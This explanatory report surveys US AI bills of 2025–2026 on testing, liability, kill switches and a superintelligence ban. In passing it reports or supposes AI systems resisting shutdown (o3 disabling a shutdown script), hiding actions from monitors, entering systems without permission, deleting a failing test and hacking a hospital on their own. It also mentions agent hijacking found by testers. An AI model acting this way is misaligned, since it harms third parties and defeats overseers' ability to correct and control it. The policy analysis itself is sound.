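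Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties to help expose problems that testers may never see. The bill would bar companies from punishing workers who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or substantial dangers to the public. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not rule in time, sue in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

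Grassley's bill covers contractors and employees in any role, while SB 53's special protections cover only employees who work on risk. The bill would complement government testing well, because an official testing a finished model would probably not discover that managers had canceled a worrying experiment six months earlier, but the engineer running it would know.

### Who could stop a release

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Would a bad result stop the release? |
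|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | No fixed period, but the developer must join before release | No |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, as reported | Government auditors | When the Secretary of Commerce sends them | Possibly, with a role for the courts |
| Warner's July bill | NSA | At least 21 days before release | No |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | Continuously, with an audit before release | Apparently, if the model did not meet federal safeguards |
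| Executive Order 14409 | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | Apparently not, since taking part is voluntary |

Government testing is useful even without a power to stop the release. A company that learns of a dangerous flaw will often fix it to protect its customers and reputation. If it ignores the warning and people die, the government's report would probably be damaging evidence in a lawsuit. But these pressures are weakest when a competitor is about to release a similar model and a delay could cost the company billions of dollars. The government would then know about the danger but might have to look for another law that allowed it to act.

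### Can officials judge a model in time?

The testing workload looks manageable. Epoch AI's projections from early 2025 imply about 57 new models a year trained with more than 10^26 operations between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. If officials spent 21 days on each, they would have about three under review on an average day (57 × 21 ÷ 365). Releases tend to come in clusters, and updated versions would add work, but many of the models would be well behind the frontier and need less attention.

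It is less clear whether the government has enough people who can do the work. Its main civilian testing office is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act proposed $100 million a year. Even that would be modest for an office that had to compete with AI companies for staff and buy enough computing power to test their models thoroughly. CAISI's position is also insecure because a commerce secretary created it and no statute requires it to exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

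CAISI's published work shows that a small office can find serious problems. In 2025 it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an outsider take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models.

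The DeepSeek report came out about six weeks after the newest model it covered, twice the 21 days in Warner's bill. This doesn't show that 21 days is too short, because writing a public report takes longer than warning a company privately. But testers also need time to learn how to get the best performance out of a model. If they stop too early, they may conclude that it can't do something a patient attacker will later get it to do.

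OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI in a policy blueprint that would make it the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that the blueprint's requirements would have to come in a certain order and depend on conditions that OpenAI had not spelled out. The same warning applies to the Senate proposals, because a law can require companies to submit models for testing sooner than the government can build an experienced team to test them.

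A three-week review is therefore better suited to finding reasons to stop a release than to certifying that a model is safe. Testers who get a model to give working instructions for a biological weapon have shown that it is dangerous, but a failed attempt shows only that their methods did not work in the time available. Congress could let a release go ahead unless officials found a specific danger by the deadline, and give them the power to keep testing afterwards. If companies needed government approval before releasing a model, staff shortages would delay releases.

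The Risk Evaluation Act covers a developer from the beginning of training, so the Energy Department could examine early versions before the model is finished. It could also look for dangers that arise inside the company. A review that begins 21 days before release may miss the start of these dangers, because employees may have given the model access to the company's own systems months earlier.

### Is "reasonable" too vague to obey?

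Much of American law depends on the word "reasonable". Drivers, doctors and manufacturers must all take reasonable care, and they can mostly do so without a complete list of what that requires. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court even allowed criminal charges under an antitrust law that courts had read to prohibit only unreasonable restraints of trade. So a company would probably struggle to persuade a court that the word "reasonable" alone made a duty of care unconstitutional.

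A well-known test, suggested by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, also gives the word some content. Under this test, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution would reduce the probability without eliminating it, P is replaced by the amount of the reduction.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $1 trillion. Under Hand's formula, the company should install the safeguard if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000. The formula applies to each precaution separately, so this holds however profitable the model is. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk, the company could skip the safeguard if the model's total benefits already outweighed its total risk.

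The formula works best for cheap precautions. An expert who can't say whether a model's overall risk is 0.1% or 5% may still be confident that better protection for its weights lowers the risk by more than 1 in 100,000. But a delay that would cost the company $5 billion is worth it only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 200. Careful experts could easily disagree about whether it does, and the most important decisions about a dangerous model are likely to be of this kind.

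Frontier developers have very little established practice or case law to show them what reasonable care means, while doctors have centuries of practice and thousands of court decisions. Developers could copy each other's precautions, but the whole industry may be taking too few. A vague duty would also give the Secretary of Commerce another way to favor or punish particular companies, by demanding more proof from some than from others.

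Advocacy groups object instead that companies would have too much influence over the standard. Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking that the government "set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". If a developer only had to prove that its precautions were reasonable, and officials lacked the expertise to challenge its evidence, the company's own view of what was reasonable might become the legal standard.

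Both complaints are reasons to combine the duty of care with published minimum standards like those Cantwell wants NIST to write. A company would know, for example, that it had to protect its weights to a stated level and run certain tests before release. The broader duty would still apply to dangers the standards did not cover, so a company could not defend an obviously reckless release by showing that it had met them. Congress could also have officials tell a company in writing what was missing from its proof and give it a short time to respond before imposing a penalty. That would not settle what is reasonable in the hardest cases, but companies could find out what the government expected before they had to pay a fine.

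## Liability bills: who pays when a model causes harm

A company that breaches a duty of care may owe the government a fine, but the people its model hurt have to sue to get compensation. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

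Under current law, it is often unclear whether a developer is liable when its model causes harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage caused by AI agents or how careful a developer has to be. Four proposals in Congress would make it easier to win a suit against a developer, and a fifth would block some suits.

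### What an injured person must prove today

Suppose a medical supplier tells an AI agent to find new customers. Although nobody told it to hack anything, the agent breaks into a hospital's network to copy its purchasing records. The emergency room's computers crash, a patient dies, and the hospital loses $5 million.

The patient's family could sue the supplier or the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the defendant owed the patient reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so caused the death. These rules come mostly from state courts and vary by state. The hospital would have a harder case, because many states don't allow negligence suits over purely financial losses. It would have to argue that the crash damaged its property, and courts haven't settled whether lost data counts as property damage.

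The family could also sue under product liability law. The maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, which lawyers call strict liability. The family must still prove the defect, and in many states that means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. This is easier to show for a saw with a missing guard than for a model, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers set in training. The family's experts would have to show that different training or a better filter would have prevented this break-in, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

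The developer could also argue that software is not a product. Courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a similar suit, in which a woman sued xAI because its chatbot had altered her photographs into sexual images. She did not sue the users who had asked for the images.

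AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports general agreement that the law does not cover content a company's own model helped produce.

Even if the family proves a defect, it must still show who caused the death. The developer will say the supplier gave the agent too much freedom, and the supplier will say it bought a tool that should not have been able to hack a hospital. There may also be a software vendor between them, and an employee may have started the agent without permission.

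If a criminal directed the model, the developer has a stronger defense, because a court can find that the crime, rather than the product, was the legal cause of the harm. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company they said had made the fertilizer in the bomb, arguing that it could have made the fertilizer harder to detonate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the deaths.

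But someone who makes a crime easier is sometimes liable for the harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), another appeals court held a landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant, because there had been earlier attacks and the landlord had let the building's security decline. No court has decided a case about a developer whose own tests show that a model can help make a biological weapon, but such a developer looks more like that landlord than like the fertilizer company.

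When an agent hacks on its own, there may be no criminal at all. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. But it generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and a company may not know what its agent is doing. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Dickinson Wright is more optimistic about existing law and thinks a company is generally responsible for the tools it uses. Both could be right, since a victim might win a negligence suit against a careless company but get nothing from a careful one.

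### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would settle whether AI is a product by declaring it one. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

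The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It covers almost any software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a small company's scheduling program would count as well as a frontier model. A person can win damages from the developer by proving any of these:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it failed to take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings;
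- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

Under the bill, a developer is strictly liable for a dangerous defect and owes damages even if it "exercised all possible care". For a claim of careless design, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not specify how to prove a defect under the strict liability claim. Courts would probably borrow a test from state law, and developers would ask them to require claimants to prove a safer alternative there too.

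Several provisions would help the patient's family. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so the developer could not avoid liability by saying it never meant the agent to hack. For a claim of careless design, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of a specific flaw. The reference to foreseeable misuse would help if a criminal had directed the agent, but the family would still have to prove that the defect was a "proximate cause" of the death, so a judge could still reason as the court did in the fertilizer case.

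A developer would not have to warn about dangers that are obvious to an ordinary adult user, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen when the system left the developer's control. It would not be strictly liable if a customer's unanticipated modification was the sole cause of the harm. Complying with safety regulations would help the developer's defense but would not guarantee that it won the case.

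A business that uses AI, which the bill calls a deployer, would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The medical supplier did neither, so the court would normally dismiss the case against it. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the supplier could owe everything the developer would have owed.

Only individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue in federal court for damages, court orders and legal costs. The hospital might not be able to sue, because courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being. The bill defines "person" to include companies, and its headings mention harm to businesses, but the provision on who may sue says "individual." Congress could fix this by adding one word, and would need to if it wanted the bill to cover the main victims of hacking.

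The bill would also override contracts in which a developer unreasonably limits its liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which raises fairness concerns, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

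### Two bills on hacking by agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, which would extend the CFAA to companies that develop or operate AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack.

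*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability at a hearing the day before the article was published. His bill is milder than strict liability because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. It still goes well beyond the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which expressly bars civil suits under it for negligent software design.

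Frontier developers could not easily claim ignorance, since they routinely test their models' hacking skills and publish the results. The harder question in most cases would be whether the safeguards were reasonable. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue to stop hacking by AI agents, and both operators and developers could face criminal charges. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Prosecutors could apparently charge a developer that only had "reason to know" of the danger, a low standard for a crime.

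RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, likened the proposal to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison works fairly well when a criminal directs an agent, but not in the hospital example, where the agent acts on its own.

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act is stricter. She released a draft on 7 October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties, such as the patient or the hospital, neither bought the agent nor agreed to its terms of use. Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. It would therefore have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. The family would not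 have to find out what the developer should have done differently, which is the hardest part of a negligence case.

### Blackburn's draft and Lummis's shield

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft in March 2026. Its liability section closely resembles the AI LEAD Act, judging by the description in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026). Developers would face claims for negligence, defective products and broken warranties. Businesses that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would count as developers, and contracts could not waive the injured person's rights.

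Blackburn's draft would add a duty for chatbot developers to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to users, repeal Section 230 after two years, and override some state AI laws. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), Manatt judged that the draft was unlikely to advance in its current form but that its liability provisions might reappear in narrower bills.

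Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would reduce developers' liability for errors by AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use to serve clients. If the AI misread a scan and a doctor relied on the result, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice but generally could not sue the developer.

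To earn this immunity, the developer must publish documents describing how it built, tested and instructed the model. It must also tell professionals about the model's known weaknesses and keep the documents up to date. It loses the immunity if it was reckless or committed fraud. The bill uses immunity to encourage disclosure, whereas SB 53 punishes companies that don't disclose. But a doctor may be unable to detect a flaw that the developer missed, and would have to pay for the resulting harm alone. The immunity would not apply to the hospital break-in, because no professional was using the agent to serve the patient.

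| Bill | Who could sue whom | When the developer pays | Main defense or limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals and attorneys general could sue developers and some deployers | Carelessness, broken promise or dangerous defect | Sole cause was an unanticipated modification (strict claim) | Damages, court orders; penalties in federal government suits |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking victims and attorneys general could sue operators and developers | It had reason to know the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | Reasonable safeguards | Civil liability, court orders, criminal penalties |
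| CLAIM Act (draft) | Third parties could sue developers | Its agent caused the harm, even if it took reasonable care | Reasonable care is no defense | Damages |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft) | Injured people could sue developers and some deployers | Much as in the AI LEAD Act | Claimant must usually show a safer alternative design | Damages |
| RISE Act | A professional's client could sue the professional, not the developer | Recklessness or fraud, or a failure to disclose | Immunity for developers who disclose | No new remedy |

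None of these proposals appears to have reached a committee vote by 4 December 2026.

### Why make developers pay?

If an agent's break-in does $5 million of damage to a hospital and the agent's developer pays nothing, the developer has little financial reason to prevent the next one. If the developer has to pay, a $1 million safeguard that prevents one such break-in becomes a good investment. Hawley predicted that the prospect of liability would make developers "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

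An advantage of liability over detailed regulation is that officials do not need to know which safeguards work. The developer usually knows more about its own models than anyone else, and it keeps the money it saves by finding a cheap way to prevent accidents.

Strict liability gives developers a stronger incentive to prevent harm than negligence does. In a negligence case, the victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, so a developer can ignore precautions that outsiders would never think of. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if no one can identify a precaution it missed, so it has a reason to look for precautions itself. It also pays for accidents that happen despite every sensible precaution, and it may delay releasing a model if the risk of such accidents is large enough.

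### When the harm is larger than the company

No company can pay damages larger than its assets and insurance. Suppose an uninsured developer worth $50 billion sells a model that causes a $500 billion catastrophe. If the victims win in court, the developer goes bankrupt. Its shareholders lose their $50 billion but generally keep everything else they own, and the victims never receive the other $450 billion.

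This also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average, it would prevent $500 million of harm a year but save the developer only $50 million. If the safeguard costs $200 million a year, a developer that thinks only about its own losses will not buy it, although society would come out $300 million ahead. The developer would also turn down any other such safeguard that costs between $50 million and $500 million a year, even though society would benefit.

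The decision to release a model has the same problem. If a release would earn $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of the catastrophe, the expected harm is $5 billion. The developer's own expected loss is only $500 million, so it goes ahead. Making the possible catastrophe ten times worse would not change its calculation, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion, but even they could cause more harm than they could pay for. At $10 million per life, an engineered disease that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. Concern for reputation or human life may make executives more careful than financial liability alone would. The threat of prison in the Hawley-Murphy bill may do so too, since bankruptcy would not protect them from it, but that bill covers only hacking.

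Bessent's argument is therefore much stronger for accidents whose damages a company can pay than for the catastrophes that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address.

### Insurance, punitive damages and a public backstop

One way to fix this is to require developers to carry insurance. If the developer in the example had to insure the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year at a risk of 2 in 1,000. The safeguard would cut the premium to $500 million, so spending $200 million on it would make sense. The developer would pay for the risk every year, before anything had gone wrong, and the insurer would want to inspect its safety practices.

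No insurer would sell a policy large enough to cover an AI catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers roughly $100 billion in today's money, but that loss was spread over many companies, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. Congress could require a smaller policy of perhaps $10 billion, which would help the victims of moderate accidents. It would do little about the largest risks, because the insurer would have no financial stake in harm beyond the first $10 billion.

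Weil proposed in a 2024 article that courts use punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) to make developers pay for near misses. Suppose an agent escapes the control of a developer worth $50 billion and does $10 million of damage before someone stops it. If the escape had led to a $500 billion catastrophe, victims could never have collected $450 billion of their losses. If about one in a hundred such escapes would end that way, the developer should pay a hundredth of the $450 billion, or $4.5 billion, for each escape. The developer could afford that, and it would have a strong reason to prevent the next escape.

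The calculation depends on the one-in-a-hundred estimate, which would be little more than a guess. Weil would allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness, which most states require. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and this award would be 450 times. The victim's lawyers could respond with *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court considered the harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused as well as the harm it did cause.

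Large awards for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for not reporting an escape would do little to deter a company that expected to pay $4.5 billion if it reported one. Weil's proposal would therefore need much stronger reporting rules and whistleblower protections.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a third model. Congress passed it because private companies would not build nuclear power plants if one accident could ruin them. The operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims.

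An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act would guarantee victims some money. It would also give developers a reason to watch each other, since each would owe part of the bill for a competitor's accident. But only a handful of frontier developers would share the cost, compared with more than 90 American reactors under the existing act. Critics of Price-Anderson also regard its limit on liability as a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the risk of harm above $16 billion.

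The government could avoid the subsidy by charging for its protection. In the example, a fair yearly fee for covering the missing $450 billion would be $900 million, falling to $450 million if the developer installed the safeguard. The government could provide this coverage where private insurers could not, because it can bear much larger losses. But officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and they have no better data than the insurers. If their estimate was too low, the fee would be too low as well, and the government would still be subsidizing dangerous models.

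### What liability might discourage

The case against new liability is strongest for developers who publish their model weights. They cannot control the copies that others download, and may earn no revenue from those copies to pay for insurance.

The AI LEAD Act would protect these developers less than it appears to, because a modification counts as "substantial" only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers know that people strip the safeguards from published models, so a court could easily find that the developer should have anticipated this. Together with the rule on foreseeable misuse, this might make a developer liable for what other people do with its model years after its release.

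This doesn't mean open-weight developers should be exempt. If publishing a model lets a terrorist make a weapon he could not otherwise have made, the victims suffer the same harm whether or not the developer charged for the model. A negligence rule would be a reasonable compromise. Liability would depend on whether the developer tested for the danger before publishing and how much the model added to what was already available. A developer could then publish a model no more dangerous than existing ones without fearing liability for every later misuse.

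Defending a lawsuit can cost millions of dollars even if the company wins, and Google can afford that more easily than a start-up. The AI LEAD Act's rule on insolvent developers would put start-ups at a further disadvantage, because a hospital that bought from a start-up could become liable in its place if it went insolvent. The hospital's lawyers would advise it to buy from a rich company and to avoid models from Chinese developers, who might ignore an American judgment.

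Strict liability might also lead developers to withhold models that would do more good than harm. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm, and the developer could earn $1 billion from it. Society would gain a net $8 billion from its release. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release the model. Under a negligence rule, the developer would release it if it had taken reasonable care.

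This has happened with vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove two of its three American manufacturers out of the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A tax on AI use could pay for common injuries in the same way. But an AI fund that collected $1 billion a year and paid for nothing else would need 500 years to save enough for the catastrophe in the example.

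## Bills to shut down or ban AI systems

Companies pay damages only after a catastrophe, and none could cover the cost of a large one. Two bills in Congress are meant to prevent catastrophes instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to turn off their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from building the most powerful systems.

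### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill's duties apply only to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, or a product containing one. It must offer the system to others through an online service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year.

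This bill counts only revenue from the AI, whereas SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue. So a company that kept its only model for its own use would not be covered, however dangerous the model was. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model could be covered, because the bill applies to operators as well as developers. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

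A covered company must be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define shutting the system down or mention training, which SB 1047's shutdown duty expressly included. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup so that a shutdown doesn't disrupt critical infrastructure. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights so that a shutdown can be reversed.

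The Secretary can issue an order after any of four kinds of incident outside structured testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

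The thresholds for death and damage are much lower than California's, and three of the four types of incident require no harm. The last type, a loss-of-control scenario, is very broad. Read literally, its definition would cover an agent that is asked to fix a program and deletes the test the program was failing, and the company would have 15 days to report it. The Secretary could not lawfully shut down a whole product over it, because an order must be proportionate to the incident.

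The bill's text lets the Secretary act only after an incident has occurred, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If testers found that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, the Secretary would apparently have to wait for deaths or damage before acting. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would allow action based on the risk alone.

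A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a second, final order. But the Kill Switch Act sets no date on which an order expires. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day.

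The bill has no rule for copies of a model that the developer doesn't control. Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights and 40 cloud companies offer the model to customers. The Secretary could order the developer to shut off its own service if it earned enough from the model to be covered, and could do the same to any host that met the revenue test. Smaller hosts and anyone with a private copy could keep running the model. The Secretary must consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions, but no regulation can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Requiring every copy to have a working off switch would effectively ban publishing weights.

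Lieu has mostly based his argument on models whose developers keep the weights private. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he points to hacking by "advanced closed-weight models". A kill switch suits these models well because the developer controls every authorized copy, but it would fail if a thief or the model itself had already moved the weights elsewhere.

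### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* initially defined it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

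The ban on building or deploying such a system is permanent. If someone built one, a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise its destruction.

The bill would also pause development of less powerful systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The pause would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president, who nominates a department's leaders, and on the Senate, which confirms them. A president who wanted development to resume would have a reason to fill the posts quickly and approve lenient rules. The pause could last for years under a president who preferred it, since federal departments nearly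 always have vacancies.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

People who violate the ban or the pause, or try to, could spend up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business. The prison sentences are probably the more credible threat, because prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a company like Google when doing so would also shut down services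 unrelated to the offense.

The bill faces long odds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

Whether a model exceeds human performance in most domains depends first on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a model does better than the average adult on 80 of 100 mental tasks, better than a typical professional on 55, and better than the best expert on 20. It meets the standard by the first two comparisons but not by the third. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because a chatbot would do better on written exams than on months-long projects.

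A model that only matched people across a broad range of tasks would have met the original definition, but it would not necessarily meet the definition as reworded in September. The other half of the definition concerns the ability to disempower humanity. No public evidence shows that any model on sale could do this, and nobody could safely run a full test.

The bill also lists more specific abilities, and accounts of their legal effect differ. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. Stan describes one of these, the ability of a system to change its own functions, as a warning sign for officials to watch for. Crowell & Moring treats several such abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence. Some models on sale already appear to have them:

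| Ability | Does a model on sale have it? |
|---|---|
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Possibly, depending on how much help counts |
| Deceiving humans | Yes; nearly any chatbot can bluff in a game |
| Modifying its own functions | Partly; an agent can rewrite its instructions and tools, but usually not its weights |
| Speeding up AI research | Yes, if writing code for researchers counts |
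| Entering secured systems without permission | Apparently; Claude models did so at three organizations, according to MeriTalk |
| Continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down | In some tests; Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown script |

If any one of these abilities were enough for a ban, the bill would outlaw almost every general chatbot on sale. Casar can't mean this, since he says the bill would leave many AI systems alone. The sponsors could limit the deception criterion to models that deceive their own developers to get around safety controls, so that the ability to bluff at poker would not by itself make a model illegal. SB 53 uses a similar test in its definition of a reportable incident.

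### AI that designs more capable AI

Recursive self-improvement is a worry because AI might design each new generation of AI before people understand the last. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to develop itself without human involvement and that the industry needed a "brake pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*).

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that his bill targets recursive self-improvement. Two other Democrats have made it more central to their proposals. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna of California, a cosponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who deployed an unauthorized system or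 disabled its safeguards could face criminal penalties. The bill would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations. As of 18 November, Khanna had not introduced it.

Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has published a framework that would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Khanna's prohibition would end once the safeguards existed, but Crowell & Moring mentions no such condition for El-Sayed's. The framework would also create an independent AI safety agency and require companies to report breaches. El-Sayed cannot introduce a bill until he takes office in January.

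A ban on models "capable of" self-improvement has the same problem as a ban on models capable of deception. Companies already use AI to write code for new models, and officials would have to decide when that help counted as designing the model. If the law covered only AI that worked with no human input, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Congress could instead regulate the activity, for example by requiring a qualified person to review and approve the design of every large training run. An inspector could check compliance from records, without having to judge what the model might do if left alone.

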